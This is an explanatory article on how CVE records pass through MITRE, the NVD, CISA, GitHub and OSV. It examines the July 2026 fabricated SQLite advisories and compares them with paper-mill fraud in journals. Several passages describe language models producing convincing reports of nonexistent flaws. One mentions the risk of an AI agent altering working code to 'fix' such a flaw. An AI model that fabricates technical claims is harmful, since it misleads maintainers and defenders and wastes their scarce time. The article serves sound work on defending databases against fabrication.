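# Protecting vulnerability databases from mass-produced fabricated reports

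## How a vulnerability report becomes a trusted database entry

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that could be used to break its security. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given publicly known vulnerabilities shared identifiers, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that a software company, a hospital's IT staff and an automated scanner can all use the same name for the same flaw. Each entry is called a CVE record. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the programme behind the list, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August. Other public databases copy the records and add to them. The best known is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by another US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). About 300,000 people used it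 in the 30 days before 7 April 2026, according to NIST figures in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

Few users of a vulnerability database can check an entry themselves, and the database would be of little use to them if they had to. They rely on curators, the database staff and software developers who decide whether a report is added and whether it stays. Language models have made that job harder because they can produce a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw with almost no effort from the sender, while showing that the report is false still takes a skilled person's time. A fabricated report is one whose central technical claims are invented (the code it quotes, the crash it describes, the fix it cites), whether or not the sender knows. Some have reached the databases, including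 the July 2026 records about SQLite, a database engine that runs inside many other programs.

Scientific journals also face mass-produced fabrication from paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or low-quality scientific papers and sell authorship on them. A journal that has published such a paper can issue a retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on it. How much a vulnerability database can learn from journals depends on who checks a report, and what they check, between the finder's first email and the alert a company receives.

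### From the finder to a CVE record

Suppose someone studying a small open-source library for reading image files writes a report of a flaw in it. According to the report, a specially made picture causes the library to write past the end of a block of memory, which lets an attacker run code on any server that accepts uploaded images. The report may or may not be accurate.

The finder normally tells the supplier first. The supplier is the company or project that makes the product, and in open source its developers are called maintainers. Finder and supplier agree privately on a fix and a date, and the supplier then publishes an advisory, a notice describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Nobody is better placed than the supplier to judge the claim, but the CVE Program does not require finders to take this route. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*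 (2026), other participants should agree when a supplier finds that a vulnerability exists. They need not agree when the supplier finds that none does, and the finder can dispute that answer.

The CVE identifier comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many of the more than 530 CNAs are suppliers covering their own products; others are research groups, bug bounty companies, national response teams or vulnerability databases. The CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it directs another CNA to assign the identifier.

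The two volunteers who maintain the imaginary library are not a CNA, so requests about their code go to MITRE, a CNA of last resort that handles what no other CNA covers. The finder logs in with a Google account and fills in a form. MITRE warns of delay if the request lacks the type of problem, the vendor, the product, its version, a description or a link to a reference. The finder must also state that they believe in good faith that the vulnerability is unique and valid.

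The main check on the whole path is MITRE's review before publication. Its staff assess "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, a standard that leaves them considerable discretion, and whether the essential details are public. They prefer a request from the supplier but will accept one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. They leave coordination to the supplier and finder. A CNA should ordinarily make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier, but the rules allow a CNA of last resort to skip this for suppliers who are not CNAs, so the two volunteers could first hear of the flaw when the record appears. If a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still cannot decide whether to assign an identifier, it should err on the side of assigning one.

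The finished record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, give the type or cause of the flaw if the CNA can determine it, and describe the flaw in English. It must also cite at least one public reference, other than the record itself, with enough information to support the record. No requirement prohibits using the finder's own web page as that reference.

### Scores, product names and copies

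Software can't easily act on a bare record, so enrichment adds a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected products. NIST's systems automatically copy each new record into the NVD, usually within an hour. For the records that NIST still selects for analysis, its *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how an analyst reads the references, searches the web for more, classifies the weakness, assigns a score if there is none, and lists the products. A second analyst then checks the result. Both use only public material, and NIST's *General Information* (2022) states that the NVD "does not actively perform vulnerability testing". For the image library, that material may be only the finder's write-up. The second analyst can catch a wrong product name, but neither analyst has run the code.

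CISA has also enriched records since May 2024. heise online's *CVEs* explains that CISA works in its own section of the record and may not alter the CNA's. If the CNA later supplies a score or weakness type, CISA withdraws its version, and a notice from the CVE Program says the CNA's data should take precedence in any conflict. An inflated score from the CNA therefore takes precedence over a more realistic one from CISA.

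The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns answers about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. The questions cover whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, whether the attack requires a login or a click from a user, and how much secret data, control or working service the victim loses. In version 3.1, scores of 9.0 and above are critical, and a 9.8 typically means that the flaw is easy to attack over the network without a login or any help from a user, and that the victim loses nearly everything. The formula does not check the answers, so an invented flaw gets as precise a score as a real one.

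Vagueness can raise the severity score further. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, analysts assume the worst case where details are missing, and they give a vulnerability published with no details at all a 10.0. NIST adopted this rule for suppliers who announce a flaw but decline to explain it. The precaution is sensible there, but it can also inflate the score of a fabricated report that lacks details because the flaw doesn't exist. An odd score doesn't expose a fabricated report, because honest scorers often disagree. When the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had two of its specialists independently score each of 69 vulnerabilities, they gave identical answers for only 8.

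The NVD also records which products a flaw affects, using the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a scheme of standard, machine-readable names for products and versions. The analyst adds a statement of which names the flaw applies to, and a company's tools compare it with the company's inventory of installed software. Writing these statements is the slowest part of enrichment, and CISA stopped writing them in December 2024 partly for that reason. NIST is now the only US government source.

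Developers more often see the record in databases organised by software package, such as the GitHub Advisory Database, run by the code-hosting company GitHub. GitHub's staff review some of its advisories for validity and match them to packages. Only these reviewed advisories trigger Dependabot, the company's service for warning projects that depend on a vulnerable package. The unreviewed ones come straight from the NVD feed, and GitHub says that it has not checked them for validity or completeness. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, counted 288,604 advisories up to August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, about 8%. Many of the other 92% concern software outside the package systems that GitHub covers, so an advisory is not suspect just because it is unreviewed. But an unreviewed advisory is a copy of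 the NVD entry and does not independently confirm it.

OSV, Google's open-source vulnerability database, used to depend heavily on NVD data, so slow processing at the NVD delayed its entries. Lowe (2026) announced in *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data* that OSV now also takes records directly from the CVE list if it can identify an open-source code repository and the versions involved. This gets real warnings to developers sooner, but it also leaves less time to stop false ones. The processing steps described in OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions* work out versions, package names and cross-references between identifiers, but none of them tests whether the flaw is real. OSV asks anyone who finds an error to correct it at the source.

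By now the image library's entry exists in several places, all relying on one assessment at MITRE unless GitHub's reviewers have also looked at it. A scanner at a hospital finds the library inside the patient portal, matches the version and opens a ticket marked critical. Someone has to work out which applications contain the library, whether an attacker could reach the reportedly vulnerable function, and whether an upgrade would break anything. If the flaw is imaginary, there may be no fixed version to install, and the scanner will keep flagging the library until someone shows that the record is wrong or gets permission to ignore it. That permission can be hard to get. A CISA official told a security conference in August 2026 that security leaders need to think about how to persuade their superiors that not patching something is ever an option.

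In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set their patching priorities by risk, so a high severity score alone should count for less there. CyberScoop lists four factors that raise a flaw's priority: a publicly exposed system, an attack that criminals can fully automate, takeover of the target, and evidence of real attacks. Someone fabricating a report can claim automation and takeover as easily as a severity score of 9.8. However, they cannot make the agency's own server public, and they would have to fabricate evidence of real attacks separately.

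### Four kinds of bad report

The claim about the image library could be wrong in several ways, and they call for different handling.

A vulnerability report could be fabricated, or the finder could be honestly mistaken. A fabricated report might quote a function that the library has never contained and the output of a crash that never happened. An honest finder might see a real function that copies data without checking its length, but miss that the calling code checks the length a few lines earlier. Everything in that report is genuine except the conclusion, so a maintainer can answer it by pointing to the earlier check.

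Some reports describe a real bug with no security effect. For example, a damaged image might make the library's demonstration program close with an error message, after which the user reopens it. Under the CVE rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The distinction can be hard to draw, because the same crash in a server that thousands of people depend on would interrupt their service, and loss of availability is a security impact. A duplicate report describes a real vulnerability that already has an identifier, perhaps because another finder reported it through a different CNA or because two products contain the same faulty code. Products that share the vulnerable code should share one identifier, and CNAs should ask requesters whether they have already applied elsewhere.

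CNAs have long experience with duplicates and reports of things that aren't bugs. *All American CVE Rejects*, by the security company runZero, counted 1,648 rejected identifiers labeled 2025. CNAs had rejected 1,545 of them before publication, typically for being duplicates or not bugs. Only 85 of the year's roughly 40,000 records were rejected after publication. Either very few bad records are published or very few are later removed, and the count doesn't show which. Fabricated reports also take more work to check than the familiar kinds, because the curator cannot rely on any of the evidence and has to compare each quoted line with the actual product.

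A curator who rejected every report that read like machine prose would lose a growing share of the real findings, because a person who has found a real flaw may have a language model write it up, and models now find real flaws themselves. GitHub is a CNA and published more than 7,000 identifiers between January and early August 2026. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told the security conference DEF CON that August that the first four months of the year had been full of "AI slop", but that the models had since improved and begun to produce mostly valid reports, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The remaining flawed reports had become harder to spot, and took so much time that maintainers might accept a plausible one and "fix" the code. The CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status for flaws that their models discover in certain software.

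### Why outsiders may submit at all

Accepting reports only from suppliers, who may know their products best, would immediately stop most fabricated reports, but it would also let suppliers decide which of their own flaws become public. They have reasons to stay quiet, because announcing a flaw takes engineering time and is embarrassing. Some supplier CNAs assign identifiers only to flaws above a risk threshold they set themselves, which MITRE calls a "bug bar". Other suppliers never answer email or have stopped supporting the product, although CNAs should still assign identifiers to flaws in abandoned software that people continue to use. MITRE sees its role as covering vulnerabilities that would otherwise go unaddressed, and notes that finders may prefer to report to it because it is neutral and has no commercial interests.

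The two errors also do different kinds of harm. A false record wastes working hours, sometimes a great many. A missing record can mean that no scanner checks for the flaw, while attackers who know about it can still exploit it. This difference is the best argument for assigning an identifier in doubtful cases. The argument is strong when most doubtful reports come from people who have looked at real code, but it weakens as fabricated reports multiply, because reviewing them takes time away from real flaws. It is a little weaker still where no supplier CNA exists, because MITRE says vulnerabilities reported in those cases are more likely to be low-risk and to affect software with few users.

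Finders can also report vulnerabilities to organizations other than MITRE. VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that is also a CNA, first passes a report to the CNA responsible for the product. If that CNA rejects or disputes the report, VulDB continues processing it and can still publish a record if it judges the report eligible, according to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*. This helps finders when a supplier won't admit a real flaw, but it also means a fabricated report can be considered again after the people who wrote the code have rejected it.

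## The fabricated SQLite records of July 2026

In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub account published 55 vulnerability advisories. Many were about SQLite, and others were about LibRaw, a library for reading raw photographs, and ESP32-audioI2S, which plays audio on microcontrollers. The software security company JFrog audited all 55 and found that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified its details. By the time Berger published these findings in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026), MITRE had issued CVE records for some of the reports, and the Linux vendor Red Hat had given one of them a severity score of 10.0.

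Few programs are easier to check than SQLite. Its source code is public, each release is tagged, and anyone can download the exact version that a report names. But it has only three maintainers to do the checking, according to Voss in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*.

### From publication to rejection

The CVE records give their publication time as exactly midnight on 27 July. The time looks like a default, and MITRE's timestamps are unreliable in general, as Gooding (2026) reported in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*. Three organisations' copies of CVE-2026-51302 confirm the date but not the time. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's copy, *CVE-2026-51302* (NCSC-NL, 2026), dates from 15:41 UTC on 27 July. An import tool opened Red Hat's ticket, *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), at 16:01, and the NVD published its copy at 16:17, according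 to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). MITRE had reserved the identifier on 7 June.

Petr Khartskhaev, who handled the SQLite package for Fedora, a free version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, rejected two of the records within a day. Red Hat's security staff opened Fedora tickets for CVE-2026-51296 and CVE-2026-51298 on the morning of 28 July, and he closed both soon after 13:00 UTC as "completely bogus reports", in the words of the comment on Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (2026). Both reports concerned the same code, which SQLite 3.41 did not contain. The proof of concept did not work, and the only source for either claim was a GitHub repository that SQLite's developers had never acknowledged.

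Security analysts began emailing Richard Hipp, the creator of SQLite, about the records on 29 July. In a forum post that day, *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) warned users that there were many dozens of them. Nobody he knew of had yet had time to review them all, but a random sample contained no valid ones. SUSE, a Linux company, had told him that it had run many of them through the language model Claude, which classified them as fabricated.

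JFrog's analysis followed on 30 July. MITRE was still publishing records that day. *CVE-2026-51272* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the publication of another ESP32-audioI2S record to 30 July. That record was numbered in the same run and scored 9.8.

MITRE rejected the records on 31 July. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, puts the rejection at 14:34 UTC. CVE-2026-51304 was rejected five seconds later, so MITRE was probably processing them as a batch. The first records had been public for just under four days. MITRE's notice on each says that further investigation showed "it was not a security issue", which understates the fabrication.

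That evening Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, told a security mailing list that MITRE seemed to have rejected all of the records. If so, the one real bug may have lost its identifier too. This is uncertain because Berger does not name the real bug, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, says that only some of the advisories had reached the CVE list earlier that week.

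Hipp wrote on 4 August that MITRE had never tried to contact SQLite's developers. The forum user who had asked him about this believed the CVE rules required contact. They ordinarily do, but they make an exception for a CNA of last resort, which may or may not have applied here. Hipp credited the removal to pressure from other people because, in his experience, MITRE ignores SQLite's developers. When another user linked to a guide and suggested that SQLite could become a CNA to control its own records, Hipp replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process."

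### What the source code showed

Berger published detailed findings for six of the SQLite records. All six allege a use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it. If an attacker can get their own data into the block in the meantime, the program may crash, leak secrets or run the attacker's code. This mistake is common in programs written in C, as SQLite is, so the claims looked plausible.

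| Record and score | Claim | What the source code showed | What the proof of concept did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302, 9.8 | `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg()` frees memory that `exprComputeOperands()` then uses | The second function did not exist in 3.41.0; the first frees no memory | Ran normally, no crash |
| CVE-2026-51303, 9.8 | `ExprListDelete()` leaves references to deleted items; version 3.51.3 fixed it | No such references; the file is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3, so there was no fix | Failed as invalid SQL |
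| CVE-2026-51300, 9.1 | `sqlite3ExprDelete()` leaves a pointer to a deleted expression | The two cited lines are a comment and a memory allocation; SQLite never reuses the pointer | Ran normally, with the expected output |
| CVE-2026-51297, 8.8 | `jsonParseFree()` leaves references that `jsonBlobEdit()` then uses | The second function did not exist in 3.41.0 | Stopped at a malformed-JSON error |
| CVE-2026-51296, 7.5 | `jsonRemoveFunc` uses freed memory, at lines 3555 and 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines; the real function, about 2,000 lines earlier, has no such flaw | Failed while SQLite was reading the JSON |
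| CVE-2026-51304, 7.5 | SQLite deletes a sorting list, then reads its length | The advisory gives the delete function one argument instead of two; SQLite clears the pointer straight after deletion | Sorted 20 columns correctly |

JFrog's researchers downloaded the official source and checked out three tagged versions (3.41.0, 3.51.2 and 3.51.3) to compare each claim with the code it supposedly described. They then compiled the official releases in clean containers, isolated environments that keep other software on the machine from affecting the result, and ran each proof of concept exactly as written. The builds included AddressSanitizer, a tool that raises an error when a program touches memory it has already freed. A use-after-free often does no visible damage, so without this tool, a query that ran normally would have been weak evidence that the bug was absent.

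SQLite turns each query into a small program that keeps its intermediate results in numbered slots called registers. According to the advisory for CVE-2026-51302, `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg()` frees a temporary register's memory, and `exprComputeOperands()` then reads it.

The second function is easier to check because it does not appear anywhere in the 3.41.0 source. SQLite's developers added it in mid-2025, more than two years after that version came out. The flaw could still be real, since a careless finder could have studied the current code and written down the wrong version number. Khartskhaev suspected something like that with CVE-2026-51296, whose line numbers fit the latest source, and so read the code as it stood in 3.45.0, the version that introduced it. That code returns immediately each time it frees the memory, so it cannot use the memory again.

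The flaw described in CVE-2026-51302 cannot occur in any version of SQLite, because `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg()` does not free any memory that `exprComputeOperands()` could misuse. When SQLite has finished with a temporary register, the function only adds the register's number to a short list, if the list has room, so that a later step can reuse the number.

The proofs of concept are weaker evidence than this comparison with the source. Three of the six failed because of invalid SQL or JSON before SQLite reached the code they were meant to test, so they could not show whether that code was vulnerable. These failures do suggest that the sender never saw the claimed crash, at least on the version named.

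Berger's other two arguments are weaker still. One is that GPTZero, a service that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, flagged the advisories as AI-generated. People with real findings use language models too, so AI-generated text doesn't show that a bug is fabricated. The test also covered all the advisories combined in one file, so it flagged the write-up of the real bug along with the 54 fabrications.

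The records were also missing from SQLite's own list of CVEs, which Berger calls a gold standard. SQLite's developers are more cautious about the list. They do not write CVE records, often learn of one long after fixing the bug, and ask users to point out any that are missing. A genuine record could easily be missing for its first few days. According to Voss, the list now includes the six records, with a comment that they are unreproducible and appear to be AI hallucinations.

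There is less published evidence for the total of 54 than for the six records. Khartskhaev's comment covers one more SQLite record. Red Hat later reported its own analysis of one of the six in *CVE-2026-51300* and found its products unaffected. Berger gives only the overall count for LibRaw and ESP32-audioI2S.

### How the records gained authority

MITRE's original record for CVE-2026-51302 contained little information. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), an early copy of the record, shows "n/a" for the vendor, product and version. The record cited only the advisory in the new GitHub repository and a real SQLite source file. The link to the source file led to the latest development version, not 3.41, and an ordinary source file would not be evidence of a flaw in either version.

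At about 14:30 UTC the next day, 28 July, the Dutch copy received a severity score of 9.8, little more than an hour after Khartskhaev had dismissed the two similar reports. OpenCVE's change history shows that the score was added together with answers to the questions CISA uses to set priorities: attackers could automate the attack, they would gain total control, and a proof of concept existed. All three answers could have come straight from the advisory.

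Berger writes that the NVD flagged the records as critical and that CISA agreed. But the history of CVE-2026-51302 suggests that the 9.8 score came from CISA and that the NVD displayed it. On the first day, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) had no assessment from NIST. The NVD did add a product name for SQLite 3.41.0 that scanners could match. That name reached the Dutch copy on the evening of 29 July, after Hipp had published his warning.

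A severity score of 9.8, which assumes the attacker needs no login, is arguably too high even for a real flaw of this kind. SQLite's developers point out that almost all the CVEs against their software can be exploited only by someone who can run arbitrary SQL, which few applications allow.

Red Hat's score was 10.0, higher than CISA's 9.8. Its assessment reached the Dutch copy just after midnight UTC on 29 July and listed 21 product entries, including SQLite packages in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 to 10. The scores differed only because CISA assumed that the damage would stay within the vulnerable component, while Red Hat assumed that it could spread further. Red Hat had also rewritten the description and added a paragraph on why the flaw was critical for its products. A customer comparing sources would now have found a US agency and a major supplier apparently agreeing, although both assessments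 repeated the same invented claim. By then, Khartskhaev's comment about the sibling reports had been in Red Hat's own bug tracker for eleven hours.

By 30 July Red Hat had cut the score to 7.6, still high for a flaw in code that didn't exist.

Other copies needed no human judgement. One of the LibRaw records entered the NVD at 18:16 UTC on 27 July. Fifteen minutes later it was in GitHub's advisory database, marked as unreviewed, according to a copy held by CIRCL.

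Some of these additions remained after the rejection. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), last modified on 1 August, still described the flaw as real and gave it a fourth score, 7.5. Red Hat's file for another of the six, dated 4 August and summarised in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026), listed 106 products as unaffected, one as affected and four as fixed, although there was no flaw to fix.

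### The first cheap check

MITRE's review before publication was the first point at which simple checks, none of which require running code, would have stopped the records. For CVE-2026-51302, a search of the 3.41.0 source for `exprComputeOperands` finds nothing, and CVE-2026-51297 fails the same kind of check. The first line cited in CVE-2026-51296 is about 850 lines past the end of the file, and comparing one file in two releases refutes the fix claimed in CVE-2026-51303. The remaining two records take a little longer to check because someone has to read the cited lines or see how SQLite calls a function.

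A failed search would have been a good reason to send the report back with a question and publish nothing until the finder answered. It would not have proved the flaw was imaginary, since the version number might have been the only mistake.

Coopersmith explains the lapse by saying that MITRE and most other CNAs that handle other people's code "operate on the honor system". They trust the requester to have verified the claims, because they often lack the money, or access to the software, to do it themselves. That is a fair defence when the report concerns a router or a medical device whose code is secret, but it is much less convincing for SQLite, whose code is public. Even a few minutes per report takes up a lot of staff time when the queue is long, and it isn't known how closely MITRE's staff looked at these reports. However, they had reserved the identifiers seven weeks before publication,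 which left time to check.

MITRE could also have emailed the SQLite developers, who say they usually fix bugs within hours of a report. That would have taken MITRE less effort, but it would have shifted the work to three maintainers, and with several dozen reports in the batch, that would have been a lot to ask.

CISA, NIST and Red Hat could each have run the same search later on.

### Who did it, and what it cost

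The published accounts do not identify who was behind the GitHub account or why they did it. SQLite's developers have long complained that outside researchers earn prestige, and sometimes money, based on the number and severity of the CVEs they write. That would be a sufficient motive, but there is no evidence that it applied here. The sender may instead have wanted to see how far invented reports would get, or may have pointed a language model at some source code, believed its output and submitted all of it. The last explanation fits the one real bug and the line numbers from recent SQLite code rather well, though a deliberate faker could have produced both. The advisories' file names contain their CVE numbers, so the sender probably had the identifiers before posting, which shows persistence but reveals little about who they were or what they wanted.

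Nobody has measured the burden on users either. Khartskhaev, Hipp, SUSE, Red Hat and JFrog all spent time on the records, and an unknown number of companies will have received critical alerts about SQLite during those four days. Berger warns that an AI agent sent to repair such a flaw might alter working code, but reports no case of it. Red Hat had still not closed *CVE-2026-51235 LibRaw* (2026), its ticket for one of the rejected LibRaw records, when someone edited it on 6 October.

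## How paper mills flooded scientific journals

Nobody has established who invented the SQLite flaws or why. Researchers know much more about paper mills, because the mills have to advertise. Anna Abalkina of Freie Universität Berlin calculated that the Russian mill International Publisher LLC made $6.5 million from co-authorship slots it offered between 2019 and 2021. Her conservative estimate for the whole industry is hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to infoDOCKET's *Authorship for Sale* (2025). *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites lower estimates, in the tens of millions.

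### What the customer buys

Paper mills sell to academics who need publications, often because their country or employer requires papers in international journals. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 adverts that seven mills had posted on the messaging app Telegram or on their own websites. An advert for an article usually gives its topic, the standing of the target journal and a price for each place in the author list. The median price was $788 for first author and $420 for fifth, and the most expensive place cost $5,631. These prices may not be typical, because the researchers chose mills whose adverts were easy to collect. At least one mill noticed that it was being watched and added 17,763 fake contracts to its website, which the researchers recognised because the purchase buttons did not work.

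Mills appear to reuse text to fill orders cheaply. Scancar and colleagues describe templates of ready-made sentences in which only the specialist terms change, so a paper about one gene in liver cancer could become a paper about another gene in stomach cancer.

Mills also seem to reuse images, which leaves better evidence. When articles about different experiments share a photograph, at least one of them misdescribes what happened. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, started from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers. They linked every two articles that readers had caught sharing an image and kept only the networks of 30 articles or more, which left 2,213 articles joined by 4,188 links. Within nearly every tightly linked group, the articles had come out at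 around the same time and from a narrow set of publishers, as one would expect if a mill drew on a single bank of images and placed its papers in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles.

### How the papers got in

A mill can send the same manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it. A more reliable method is to use a broker, who connects the producers of fraudulent papers with journals that will publish them. A business called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. Richardson and colleagues found from archived copies of the site that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024.

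Many employers give credit only for papers in journals that a large index such as Scopus covers, so a journal loses its value to a mill's customers when the index drops it. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, or 33%, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its website and then replaced them with new ones. Some journals on its list published papers far outside their subject, including one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

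A paper mill needs some influence over a journal to guarantee publication there. Nicholas Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates scientific fraud, found Facebook posts by a Chinese mill, Olive Academic, offering journal editors money to accept papers. Further investigation found payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed on, according to *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*, George Washington University's summary of an investigation by the journal *Science*.

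The large journal PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could look for suspicious patterns. For each of 18,329 editors, they counted the accepted articles that the journal later retracted or that readers criticised on PubPeer, and tested whether the number was higher than chance would produce. They also looked for authors whose papers went to these editors unusually often. Together, the two tests picked out 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total. They had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of the 702 it had retracted, and 25 of them had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted.

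The 30.2% figure should be interpreted cautiously because the method selected editors partly for having many retractions. The journal may also have retracted some papers because it already distrusted the editor. The method could also flag editors who were careless or worked in a field that mills favour, and the researchers had enough data to check for differences between fields only in cell biology. An innocent explanation is harder to find for one group of editors in four countries who sent most of their own papers to one another between 2020 and 2023.

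Special issues gave mills an easier way to get papers published. A special issue is a themed collection that a journal publishes alongside its regular papers, run by guest editors instead of the journal's own. Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) describes guest editors as sometimes inexperienced and eager to fill the issue, but others were corrupt. BishopBlog (2023) explains that the publisher Hindawi made a lot of money from special issues, and that a dishonest guest editor could use fake peer review to fill one with fraudulent papers. Hindawi discovered the problem after a chief editor raised concerns about a single special issue. By September 2022 it suspected "coordinated peer review rings" of reviewers and editors, it told Retraction Watch (*Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers*, 2022). Hindawi eventually retracted thousands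 of papers.

### What honest reviewers missed

Honest reviewers missed mill papers too. A peer reviewer usually checks whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results, and assumes that the experiment happened. *Addressing researcher fraud* quotes an earlier review of fraud cases, which concluded that scientists do not expect colleagues to falsify data and so do not look for it. A paper made from a good template can pass this check because its method and conclusions imitate those of real papers. The SQLite advisories similarly alleged a common type of bug in a program written in C.

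Mills also seem to prefer subjects where invented results are hard to spot. Richardson and colleagues compared six closely related areas of research on RNA, a molecule that helps cells use their genes. Journals had published ordinary corrections for 1.5% to 2.5% of the papers in each area, so readers were probably checking all six about equally closely. But retraction rates were about 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked at around 4% for two kinds of RNA that mills are thought to favour. Honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a gap.

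### Mass production from real data

Some mass-produced papers use only real data, from sources such as the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). This US government survey aims to interview and examine about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the results, and the latest release has more than 700 variables. Someone can test whether one variable, such as vitamin D in the blood, is statistically linked to an illness, such as depression. If it isn't, they can test many other pairs.

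Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched two research databases for papers of this kind and found 341 published since 2014 (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, 2025). About four appeared each year up to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Twenty-eight of the papers each linked depression to a single factor. A few such links will appear by chance if researchers test enough factors, so the team applied a standard statistical correction, treating the 28 as one set of tests, and only 13 remained significant. The correction may have been too lenient, because it could not account for links that researchers tested but never published.

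Many papers were also near copies of one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other paper, with at most small differences such as the years covered. In one year, journals published six papers on how the same measure of diet and lifestyle relates to chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. To test how easy such papers are to make, the researchers had language models rewrite three published ones and then adjusted the numbers. Each took about two hours, and none would have raised a warning in a widely used plagiarism checker.

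This shows that AI makes the work easier, but neither study establishes which of the published papers were written with it. The number of formulaic papers rose about eightfold in 2022, but ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November. Free software for extracting and analysing NHANES data was available earlier and probably explains part of the rise. Suchak and colleagues also decline to attribute any individual paper to a mill, and some of the links they reviewed may well be real.

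The NHANES papers therefore resemble a vulnerability report that quotes real code and draws an unjustified conclusion from it. Looking up the code would not expose such a report, just as confirming that the survey data exist does not show that a paper's conclusion is justified. The data can even make a weak paper more convincing, because a respected public database gives it what *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* calls "instant credibility".

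### Retracted, suspected and flagged papers

Published figures for the scale of the problem vary widely, largely because they measure different things. The lowest include only papers that journals have already retracted. *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Cheng, Yang and Allen, 2026) found 10,409 retracted mill papers in the Retraction Watch database up to 2024. Not all of these are proven cases, because the database's staff apply the "paper mill" label by interpreting the journal's notice, and publishers investigate to different standards, as Scancar and colleagues point out.

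Richardson and colleagues combined lists of suspected papers from experts who look for unexpected similarities between articles. The lists contained 32,786 papers, and journals had retracted 28.7% of those the researchers could match to a publication index. The number of suspected papers was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all scientific papers. If those rates continued for five years, the yearly number of suspected papers would grow tenfold, retracted papers about threefold, and all papers by only about a quarter. The researchers acknowledge that some of the apparent growth may come from more people looking for fraud. They also think experts have probably missed most mill papers.

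The largest recent count comes from Scancar and colleagues, who trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers and ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%) as similar to the retracted papers, but no person has examined the flagged papers individually. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

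A flag is weak evidence against any one paper. The researchers calculate that if a tenth of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the flags would be false. The overall share of flagged papers is more informative because it can be corrected for the model's known errors. In two tests, the model caught 87% of mill papers, and it wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers in one test and 1% in the other. With those error rates, a flagged share of 9.87% implies that between 7% and 10% of cancer papers came from mills. But the genuine papers in the tests came mainly from leading journals and from countries with few or no known mill retractions. If the model wrongly flags ordinary papers more often, the true share is lower. Scancar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 3% for all of biology and medicine.

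Human judgement can produce a higher figure. In *Fake publications in biomedical science*, an experienced editor inspected 215 neurology articles and judged 44 suspicious, about one in five. The sample was small and came from one field, and the figure reflects only one editor's opinion.

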